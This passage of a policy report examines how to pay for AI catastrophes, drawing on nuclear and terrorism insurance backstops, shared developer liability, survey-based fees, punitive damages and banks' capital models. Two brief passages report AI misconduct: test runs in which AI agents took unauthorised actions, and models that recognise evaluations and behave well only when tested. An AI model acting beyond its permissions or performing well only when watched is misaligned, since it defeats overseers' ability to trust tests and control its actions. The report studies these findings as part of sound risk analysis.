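| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million | The owner pays premiums every year |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total, plus a 5% surcharge if needed | Only after an accident costs more than the first layer |
| Above the limit (about $16.3 billion) | The federal government, if Congress agrees | None set in advance | After Congress acts |

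The first layer is ordinary insurance, which a pool of insurers prices. In 2025, the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the coverage limit. For AI catastrophes, Trout heard quotes of 6% to 10% of the limit.

The statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, defers the second layer's premiums until claims from the public exceed the first layer or seem likely to. If an accident does $5 billion of damage, the site's insurer pays $500 million, and the other $4.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, at about $47.4 million each. An owner of ten reactors owes about $474 million, wherever the accident happened.

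This arrangement doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of an accident. The calculation uses the number of reactors and the damage, which courts can assess afterwards. Only the cap has to be set beforehand, and Congress chose it, with an adjustment for inflation every five years. Owners have to guess the probability only if they want to know what the promise costs on average.

The drawback is that the money has to be collected after the accident. To protect the owners' finances, the law limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting a full assessment could take more than six years. The second layer has also never been used. The costliest US accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, well within the first layer.

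Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a more certain and perhaps faster source of payment than ordinary lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar US accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. The cap for an accident at one reactor is $16.3 billion, about one six-hundredth of the $10 trillion COVID estimate.

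### Is the terrorism backstop a subsidy?

After insurers withdrew from terrorism cover in 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer the cover to businesses, and in return the government repays part of their losses from a large attack, up to $100 billion for the whole programme. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer pays an amount equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, plus a fifth of its remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $1 billion loss would pay $360 million, and the government would pay $640 million. The government can later recover some of its share through a surcharge on policyholders.

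US insurers pay nothing in advance for federal protection under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, whereas Britain's equivalent scheme charges them. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then head of the Congressional Budget Office, testified that the Act moved most of the risk to taxpayers. A report quoted by the American Action Forum calls the price of terrorism cover "effectively subsidized" for the same reason. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite a 2011 study as evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard.

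RAND, a research institute, nevertheless found that taxpayers benefit overall. Its study counted the disaster aid that the government would otherwise pay to uninsured victims, according to Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007). RAND later simulated attacks that cost $14 billion to $26 billion and estimated that federal spending could be $1.5 billion to $7.2 billion higher without the Act, as Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

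Both sides can be right, because a free guarantee is a subsidy to insurers even if the government would have spent more without it. But RAND's comparison assumes that private cover would shrink if the Act lapsed. Manns (2003) found in *Insuring Against Terror?* that cover for small and medium-sized risks had already returned before the Act passed. The government has not yet paid a claim under the programme, so the estimates on both sides remain untested.

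The Act was meant to be temporary, but by September 2026 the House and the Senate had each passed a seven-year extension, though with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). An AI backstop could be just as hard to end.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, resembles the second nuclear layer. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman modelled it on the state funds that make solvent insurers cover the policies of a failed one.

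Each rival would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a regulator would approximate from the rival's computing use, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a developer owes $60 billion and can pay only $20 billion, leaving $40 billion for its rivals to cover. Four rivals with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion. If the first rival halved its score to 20, its share would drop to $10 billion.

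This avoids estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but the score is in effect a risk weight, and its suggested inputs measure a company's scale. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards would use as much computing and earn as much revenue as before, so its share would not change. Its only gain would be a lower chance of a disaster somewhere in the industry.

For Friedman, that gain is the plan's main attraction. As in a mutual, each developer would have reason to inspect its rivals, share safety tools with them and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from antitrust law. The developers might also form a mutual to spread the new cost.

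A developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only once the responsible developer has run out of money. But bankruptcy could stop that developer from fixing the problem, and its models and staff might go to a less careful buyer. Friedman therefore also considers making the rivals pay once the damage exceeds a fixed sum, and treating their payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

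Even then, the rivals could not cover the largest losses. Five developers as rich as Microsoft would together own about $3 trillion, a fifth of the larger COVID estimate, and most frontier developers are much smaller than Microsoft. A cap on each developer's share could keep one disaster from bankrupting the whole industry, but it would again leave some of the loss unpaid. The scheme also depends on a court first finding the original developer liable, which is uncertain under existing law.

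### A federal layer for AI

In September 2026, CSIS proposed covering losses in three layers. Developers or their insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would pay next, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. The amounts come from a sketch by Trout and colleagues, and CSIS says the order of the layers matters more than the exact figures.

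An industry layer for AI would have few members, so each would owe a much larger share than a reactor does in nuclear power. If five developers split a $20 billion assessment equally, each would owe $4 billion, or 20% of the total, compared with about 1% for each reactor.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop but delay it until a national database of AI incidents has supplied some loss data. It also recommends settling in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official decides. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack shows the risk of leaving such terms unsettled. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

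Incident data would help set the size of the first layer but would be of little use for the top one, since a database of ordinary failures contains no catastrophes.

CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the private market can cope, because it would never pay out. That is true of the federal budget, but a guarantee can change behaviour before anyone claims on it, which is why critics of the terrorism programme call it a subsidy even though it has never paid. Trout and colleagues suggest that the state attach conditions in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or premiums. They add that the state could give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

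### Charging for a risk nobody can measure

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives the most developed plan for charging developers for public insurance. The state would become the insurer of last resort for developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing, and would charge them a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

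The fee would essentially be the probability of a disaster multiplied by its harm. If the agency valued a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey estimate of the chance from one training run was one in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. At one in 1,000, it would be $1 billion. The fee avoids the sudden jumps that make a 99.9% quantile unusable, but it still changes in direct proportion to the survey estimate.

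The developers have an incentive to underestimate the risk, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it turns out to be more common than respondents predicted.

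Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster exceeds one in 1,000. If 30% say yes but the group had predicted 20%, each yes scores ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41. The 70% who say no, against a prediction of 80%, each score ln(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so each respondent should expect the best score from the answer they believe. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

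A developer with $100 million at stake might still lie. Trout proposes making the rewards very large, ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and surveying mostly independent experts. Developers could still collude, so Trout would add heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

The method can draw out what experts believe, but those beliefs may be wrong, and experts on AI catastrophe disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes something as bad as human extinction, and a tenth of respondents gave 25% or more. These estimates were for AI in general, and the risk from one training run would be even harder to estimate. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

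The fee Trout recommends also shares a flaw with the nuclear regulator's fee, which Trout criticises. The regulator multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so running the plant more safely did not lower the owner's fee. Trout's fee would depend on the computing used in training, so a careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount would pay the same. Trout mentions individual fees, but they would need a survey that asked about each developer.

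Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with a formula that favours projects several developers support. In the standard version, a project receives the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the fees, while a single developer's $4 million would attract nothing extra. The fees would not build up a fund for victims, so taxpayers would pay them if the disaster happened, though Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof in an existential disaster.

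### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's losses. Weil proposes using them when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it did, before any catastrophe happened.

Weil's example is a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost of releasing the system is $1 billion. If the release instead leads to a small laboratory leak that makes 40 people ill, and a court awards them $4 million, the punitive damages should reflect the $1 billion expected cost.

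The damages would have to be higher than that, because most releases never lead to a lawsuit. If the release had a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that reached a court, an award of $1 billion would cost the developer only $100 million on average. To make the average $1 billion, the court would have to award $10 billion. If the chance were one in 100, it would have to award $100 billion, which few developers could pay. The proposal therefore works best if warning accidents are fairly common. It also works best if they resemble the disaster, and Weil would impose the heaviest damages where preventing the small accident would also have made the large one less likely.

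Punitive awards on this scale are doubtful under US constitutional law. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair treatment. Nine times $4 million is $36 million, less than half a percent of the $10 billion. Current law also requires malice or recklessness, so a developer that took ordinary care with a very dangerous system would owe no punitive damages. A legislature could relax that requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limit by statute.

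Trout also objects that courts would estimate the risk erratically, and that a developer might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. Weil adds that writing a safety rule takes more knowledge than setting damages, because the rule's author must know both how large the risk is and what to do about it.

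Heavy damages for near misses could also lead companies to hide them. Pilots report tens of thousands of near misses a year to a US aviation database, and CSIS credits this to confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. The Trump administration's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Weil's damages apply only where somebody was hurt and sued, so the law could protect reports of incidents that hurt nobody. But those reports might be the best evidence of recklessness in a later lawsuit, so a developer's lawyers might advise against filing them.

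### Rules for the tail, capital for ordinary losses

All these schemes decide who pays after a disaster, or use the threat of having to pay to make developers more careful. Supporters of safety rules would rather prevent the disaster directly. A regulator would license frontier developers, test their models and block the release of any that seemed too dangerous. Capital would then cover only ordinary losses, such as claims over a chatbot's mistakes.

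The main reason to prefer safety rules is that a regulator needs less information to refuse a release than to set capital at a quantile of the loss distribution. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, that is enough to justify delaying the model until the developer fixes it, even if nobody can say whether the yearly chance of an attack is one in 500 or one in 2,000. The test may miss an ability that shows up later, and the regulator must still decide how much danger is too much. But an overcautious refusal delays a release, whereas too little capital leaves victims unpaid.

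Weil doubts that Congress or a regulator knows what makes an AI system safe, since the leading developers don't fully know either. Liability lets the people with the most expertise look for precautions that no rule requires. Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better where companies know more than regulators, and that rules work better where companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, so Shavell's analysis supports using both liability and rules.

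Supporters of safety rules also worry that a company that has posted a bond will treat it as permission to run the risk. The best-known evidence for this sort of effect is a 2000 study of Israeli day-care centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. Late pickups roughly doubled at centres that began fining parents for them, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could buy. A small fine for parents is very different from a $10 billion bond, so the study shows only that the worry is plausible.

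Nuclear law already combines liability cover with safety rules. A reactor's owner must have both insurance and a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a dangerous reactor even if its premiums are fully paid. The Department of Energy covers its nuclear contractors' entire liability for an accident, yet it can still penalise them for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations.

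Weil's plan for compulsory insurance is much closer to what the critics fear. A developer could release a system once an insurer had agreed to cover it for the amount the regulator set, so the insurance policy would replace the regulator's approval.

Combining the two can instead weaken liability if passing a safety check becomes a defence against paying. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would presume that a developer is not liable for a harm if a licensed private body had verified its system against that type of risk. According to CSIS, a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. Under such a law, a verified developer whose model caused a catastrophe might owe nothing, and under Friedman's scheme its rivals would then owe nothing either.

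## Can a tail be estimated without losses?

Risk-based capital, compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds all require someone to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. People who prefer fixed amounts or safety rules doubt that anyone can. An operator's short record without catastrophes is much weaker evidence of low risk than it may seem.

### What a clean record proves

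Suppose a developer has gone five years without a catastrophe. If the true chance of one were 45% a year, five years without one would still happen about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only when it makes the evidence rarer than that, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only a yearly chance above 45%.

For longer runs without a catastrophe, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of years, so a century would bring it down to 3%. Supporting a claim of 0.1%, the point at which a 99.9% quantile switches between zero and the full loss, would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. These bounds don't imply that the risk is anywhere near 45%. A developer may have good engineering reasons to think it is tiny, but that evidence comes from the engineering rather than the loss record.

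Nuclear regulators can pool the records of many similar machines. The 95 US reactors accumulate 3,000 reactor-years in about 32 years. Five frontier developers would need 600 years to accumulate 3,000 developer-years, and they replace their models so often that the early records would describe systems no longer in use.

Counting conversations instead of years does not tighten the bound. Suppose a developer has handled ten billion conversations over five years without a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe per conversation is then below about 3 in ten billion. At two billion conversations a year, the bound on expected catastrophes is 0.6 a year, which corresponds to a 45% chance of at least one in a year, the same as before.

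### Goldman's 25 standard deviations

Banks had far more data than this in 2007 and still got their tails wrong. That August, a Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". (A standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from their average.)

Commentators suggested that such a day should come once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated the frequency correctly, assuming that daily losses follow a bell curve. The middle column below gives their results. The last column repeats the calculation for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed curve of a kind that analysts often fit to share prices. In a fat-tailed curve, the probability of extreme values falls slowly as they get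 larger.

| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One trading day in 44 | One trading day in 49 |
| 3 | Once in 3 years | Once in 7 months |
| 5 | Once in 13,900 years | Once in 2.5 years |
| 7 | Once in 3.1 billion years | Once in 7 years |
| 25 | Once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | Once in 300 years |

The two curves are nearly identical for ordinary bad days, so a trader who had seen only those days could not have told which curve applied. They differ enormously for the days that determine how much capital is needed.

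Dowd and colleagues dismiss this point in a footnote, writing that fat tails would make the event likelier but that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference. With the curve in the last column, it moves about 133 places, and a practically impossible event becomes one that a very old bank might experience. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) has the better response, in a discussion of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners also blamed a freak event of 10 standard deviations. Even someone who had given the bell curve only a one-in-ten-billion chance of being wrong should have been almost certain it was wrong after a loss that size.

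Still, a fatter tail doesn't explain several such days in a row. If each day's result were independent, even the fat-tailed curve would produce two consecutive 25-standard-deviation days only once in about 20 million years. The days were not independent. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that a large fund, probably forced to raise cash, sold its holdings quickly, which pushed down the value of other funds' portfolios because they held much the same shares. In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) found that some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy had also withdrawn, starting on 8 August. The funds' models treated the market as something outside them, when much of the danger came from the other funds.

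### How mortgage securities earned top ratings

To turn risky home loans into safe investments, banks pooled them and sold claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the others are wiped out. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives the example of two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, pooled and split into two $1 tranches. The bottom tranche loses its dollar if either loan defaults. The top tranche loses only if both do, which has a 1% chance if the defaults are independent and a 10% chance if they always happen together. So the safety of the top tranche depends on a correlation that nobody can observe directly.

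The rating agencies had few defaults from which to estimate any of this. Subprime lending, to borrowers with poor credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and house prices rose for most of that decade. In 2007 an investment firm discovered that one of Fitch's models assumed prices would keep rising. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) compares the three-year default rates that Standard & Poor's software assumed in June 2006 with the actual defaults, by July 2009, on subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

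| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 13 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

Banks then pooled the BBB tranches into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and cut these into tranches again, and much of the result got AAA ratings. To rate these CDOs, Standard & Poor's and Moody's assumed a correlation of about 0.3 between similar mortgage securities. Specialists at one agency told MacKenzie that they had checked this figure in about 2006, using the simple model that also underlies the Basel II formula, and got roughly 0.8. They never wrote it up because rating these CDOs was another team's job. The International Monetary Fund later put losses on CDOs of this type at $290 billion.

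Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, likewise blame statistical models that left out the way a recession makes borrowers default together. (The agencies also earned their fees from the banks whose securities they rated.)

Missing data caused only part of the trouble. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010), a study of another complex credit product, found that the agencies' models gave a very low probability to the market conditions of late 2007, although conditions had been similar in 2002. Some of the data were also out of date. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* (2009) found that default models ignored a change in lenders' incentives. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure than one that keeps them. The ratings helped cause that change. By 2006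 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches and had displaced the sceptical investors who used to examine the loans.

Ospina and Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) provides serious evidence on the other side. It followed every US mortgage security issued without a government agency's backing and found that the AAA ones had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. Subprime AAA securities did particularly well. NBER's digest of the paper, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, puts total losses below $350 billion, about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis.

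AAA securities defaulted at 13 times the predicted rate, yet their investors were mostly fine because thick lower tranches absorbed losses first. Coval and colleagues found the same in a simulation. Doubling the default rate on the underlying loans from 5% to 10% cut the expected payoff of the top tranche by 0.01%, but the middle tranche of a CDO built from such securities, also rated AAA, lost half its expected payoff. A wrong probability does little harm if the buffer is large enough, which favours setting capital generously over trying to set it precisely.

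### Ten years of modelling lawsuits and fraud

Operational risk, which includes the risk of lawsuits, is the banking risk closest to the one an AI operator runs. Basel II let banks calculate capital for it with their own models, at the 99.9% quantile, and US regulators required the largest banks to do so. Most had only a few years of loss records, which they could supplement with other banks' losses, expert scenarios and an assessment of their own controls. A consortium called ORX came to hold records of some 350,000 losses from 65 firms.

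Even 350,000 losses were too few, because the quantile depends on the few largest. Suppose a bank has five losses a year above $1 million, and the chance that one of them exceeds x million dollars is 1 ÷ xᵃ. If a is 1.2, a loss above $1.2 billion should occur once in a thousand years, so the bank needs about that much capital. But after five years it has only 25 losses from which to estimate a, which gives a standard error of 0.24. At 1.44 the requirement is $370 million, and at 0.96 it is $7.1 billion. If the bank's estimate is 1.2 and it then suffers a single $1 billion loss, the estimate drops to 0.94 and the requirement jumps to about $9 billion.

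Real banks met the same problem. GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk* reports that Commerzbank's capital ratio fell because damage claims against other banks had entered the industry data its model used. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, describe how one new loss could leave the requirement unchanged if the bank filed it under one category and send it soaring under another. They also complain that capital only ever went up. After a scandal a bank would tighten its controls, and the model would then demand more capital because of the scandal. (Scott's share of the work came under a consulting arrangement with State Street, a large bank, and banks have an interest in lower requirements.)

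Cope, Mignola and colleagues, in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, called many of the problems of meeting the 99.9% standard "insurmountable". Mignola, who chaired ORX, told a conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for extrapolating from large losses to larger ones, did not solve the problem. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger showed that for one plausible pattern of losses, its estimates converge on the right answer so slowly that its quantiles can be badly off.

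In December 2017 the Basel Committee abolished banks' own models of operational risk. It said the financial crisis had shown that some banks held too little capital for this risk, and that losses from misconduct had shown how hard it is to model. The replacement formula starts from a measure of the bank's income and activity, and requires capital equal to 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. A bank that measures €20 billion must hold €2.97 billion. National regulators may adjust this amount for the bank's losses over the past ten years, but if those losses are twice the level the formula treats as normal, the requirement rises by only 24%.

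Ames and colleagues proposed two intermediate approaches. In the first, the regulator would set the tail's shape parameter, a, using data from all banks, and each bank would supply only the scale. In the second, each bank would estimate its 95% quantile, a loss it sees about once every 20 years, and the regulator would multiply that figure to estimate rarer losses. Either could work for an AI operator's everyday claims within a few years. For catastrophes, there are no data from which to set the shape, and no reason to think that the shape for chatbot claims would apply.

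### Losses whose average has no limit

For trading losses, the Committee kept the models but replaced the quantile with expected shortfall, which its 2016 rules set at the average of the worst 2.5% of cases. This would fix one defect of using a quantile for AI. The $100 billion catastrophe with a one-in-2,000 yearly chance, discussed earlier, has a 99.9% quantile of zero. But the worst 0.1% of years contains a catastrophe half the time, so expected shortfall at the same level is $50 billion. It falls in proportion to the chance, to $25 billion if the operator halves it. However, someone still has to estimate the one-in-2,000 chance. Expected shortfall also depends more on the very largest losses, which we know least about. In the bank example, the average of the worst losses is infinite when a is below 1.

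In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. People who learn about a danger from a few observations are unsure how widely the outcomes vary, and allowing for that doubt gives their estimate a fat tail even if the true distribution is a bell curve. Weitzman also assumed that the harm to people's welfare grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. Together, the fat tail and this assumption make the expected harm infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost anything to reduce the risk.

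A ladder of dollar losses gives the idea. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the loss is only five times less likely.

| Loss | Yearly chance | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 500 | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 2,500 | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 12,500 | $80 million |

Each rung adds twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each rung were a hundred times less likely than the last, the total would approach about $11 million. Telling which pattern holds requires data from the upper rungs, and no such data exist.

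The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Taken literally, the second condition implies that society would spend trillions to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting the Earth, and nobody behaves that way. Nordhaus added that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens. That argument is stronger for a climate that warms over decades than for an AI failure that spreads in days.

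Nordhaus is right that a capital requirement can avoid the infinity, because no operator can pay an infinite sum. The law can stop the ladder at some figure. Stopping it at $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $150 million a year, and stopping it at $100 trillion gives $630 million. The amount then depends on where the legislature chose to stop as well as on the estimate of risk.

### Risks that insurers priced in advance

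The best argument that estimation can work is that insurers have done it. When they began covering satellite launches in the 1960s, they had almost no record to go on, and their early prices were too low. After a run of failures in 1984 and 1985 brought claims well above premiums, they raised their rates steeply. The market survived because launches failed often enough for insurers to correct their prices within a few years, and because each policy had a modest limit.

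Nuclear power is the example closest to AI. Trout argues that reactor insurers judged the risk better than the government did, based on a 1981 study that found premiums implied serious core damage once in 400 reactor-years. The government's figure was once in 20,000.

This evidence has limits. The 1981 study came out two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected that accident. A premium also includes an allowance for the unknown, so a high one may reflect caution more than knowledge of the risk. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years with five severe core accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima), or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is a tenth of what the insurers assumed and five times the official figure, though reactors also became safer after 1979.

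Before September 2001, US insurers included terrorism cover in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and they reacted little to attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After $32.5 billion of insured losses in one day, the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

Cyber insurers have done better. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber claims that year came to only 32% of premiums, partly because policies had exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

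Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought of, but they can know about a danger without imagining its scale. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, yet insurers had not imagined an attack as large as September 11. Everyone has heard of the danger of AI catastrophe, but a regulator in 2026 can't tell whether insurers have imagined its scale.

### What experts forecast

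With no losses to count, a regulator could ask people who study AI to estimate the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants debated their estimates for months and could win prizes. One question was the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events.

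Spread evenly over 78 years, the AI experts' answer comes to about one in 610 a year and the superforecasters' to about one in 3,600. A 99.9% rule requires capital for a loss only if its annual probability is above one in 1,000. Applied to the whole industry, the rule would require capital for the full loss if the regulator believed the AI experts and none if the regulator believed the superforecasters.

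Past accuracy doesn't show which group is right, because both underestimated AI progress. They gave 8.6% and 2.3% chances that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year.

Even one group's answers have to be combined by some rule. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 25%, the median is 0.1% and the average is 2.6%. An expected-loss charge based on the average would be about 26 times as large as one based on the median, entirely because of one expert's answer.

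### Near misses and test results

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear regulators to estimate their frequency directly, so they study the events that might have led to one. For each incident, they estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. If 50 incidents in 1,000 reactor-years each had a one-in-100 chance of ending in core damage, the implied rate is one in 2,000 reactor-years. The method works because engineers know how often safeguards such as backup pumps fail.

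AI developers have data on incidents, but not on how likely an incident is to become a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, a rate of 8% with a 95% range of roughly 4.5% to 14%. That is a respectable estimate, and its range is far narrower than any the experts offer. To turn it into a chance of catastrophe, we have to multiply it by the probability that such an action causes enormous damage, which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

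Test results look more promising for ordinary losses. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, insurance claims from two years ago involve agents that could complete tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can. They therefore want insurers to use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins.

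Nuclear insurers already price partly by inspection, adding a surcharge based on an engineering rating of each site. Trout notes that the rating agrees fairly well with the regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, but this agreement doesn't show that any of the three can predict an accident.

### Findings that would change the picture

Insurers could test whether evaluations predict AI losses, at least for smaller losses, by recording each system's scores before a policy begins and later comparing claims for the same amount of use. If 1% of customers of well-scoring systems claimed in a year, against 2% for poorly scoring ones, about 2,300 customers in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A handful of insurers sharing data could do that in a year. The evidence would be stronger if claims also fell at the same company after it fixed faults found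 by its tests, since careful companies might have fewer claims only because their customers are careful too.

The scores would also have to reflect how systems behave outside the test. Some models recognise when they are being evaluated, and a system that behaves well only then would be charged a low premium but still cause a normal number of claims. Researchers could check for this by comparing test scores with logs of live use.

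No such study could measure the tail directly. To distinguish developers with a one-in-500 yearly chance of catastrophe from those with a one-in-1,000 chance, researchers would need more than 23,000 developer-years of data on each group. They could instead test the scores against progressively larger losses. If scores that predict $10,000 claims also predicted $1 million claims, and then $100 million claims, it would be reasonable to trust them for somewhat larger losses, though this could not be proved. Researchers could also check whether the failure behind each large AI loss had appeared in testing. If most of these losses came from failures that nobody had thought to test for, a good score would be no guide to the tail, however well it predicted small claims.

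## Do firms game the measure that sets their capital?

A test score that predicts AI losses well may stop predicting them once it sets a developer's capital requirement, because the developer then gains from a better score whether or not its system is safer. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Banks have calculated parts of their own capital requirements since the late 1990s, and researchers have compared the banks' numbers with what happened afterwards.

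### What a lower estimate is worth

Under the Basel II formula, a bank must hold capital equal to 7.4% of a loan to a large company with a 1% chance of default. If the bank reports a 0.5% chance, the requirement falls to 5.6%. On $100 billion of such loans, that lowers the required capital from $7.4 billion to $5.6 billion. If capital costs 7 percentage points a year more than debt, as in the earlier examples, the bank saves about $127 million a year.

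If a bank estimates a 0.5% yearly chance of default for companies whose true chance is 1%, a supervisor would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. With loans to 100 such companies, the bank should expect an average of one default every two years at 0.5% and one every year at 1%. Even at 0.5%, at least one company defaults in about 39% of years, so a single default is weak evidence against the estimate. After several defaults, the bank can blame the economy.

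A bank's risk estimates can end up too low without anyone lying. A modeller decides how many years of records to use and how far to adjust them for the state of the economy, and several answers are usually defensible. If managers prefer the answers that free up capital, the estimates will drift down. This leaves the bank with too little capital, just as lying would. Regulators can punish lying, but the remedy for drift is to give modellers fewer choices.

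### One company, two German banks

The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 made a good test possible. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use their own models to set their capital requirements, and supervisors approved those models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. The 45 banks also estimated default probabilities for loans in portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect capital.

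These banks estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year, but an estimate affects a bank's capital requirement only if the loan is in an approved portfolio. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. At the typical default probability, that difference cuts the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

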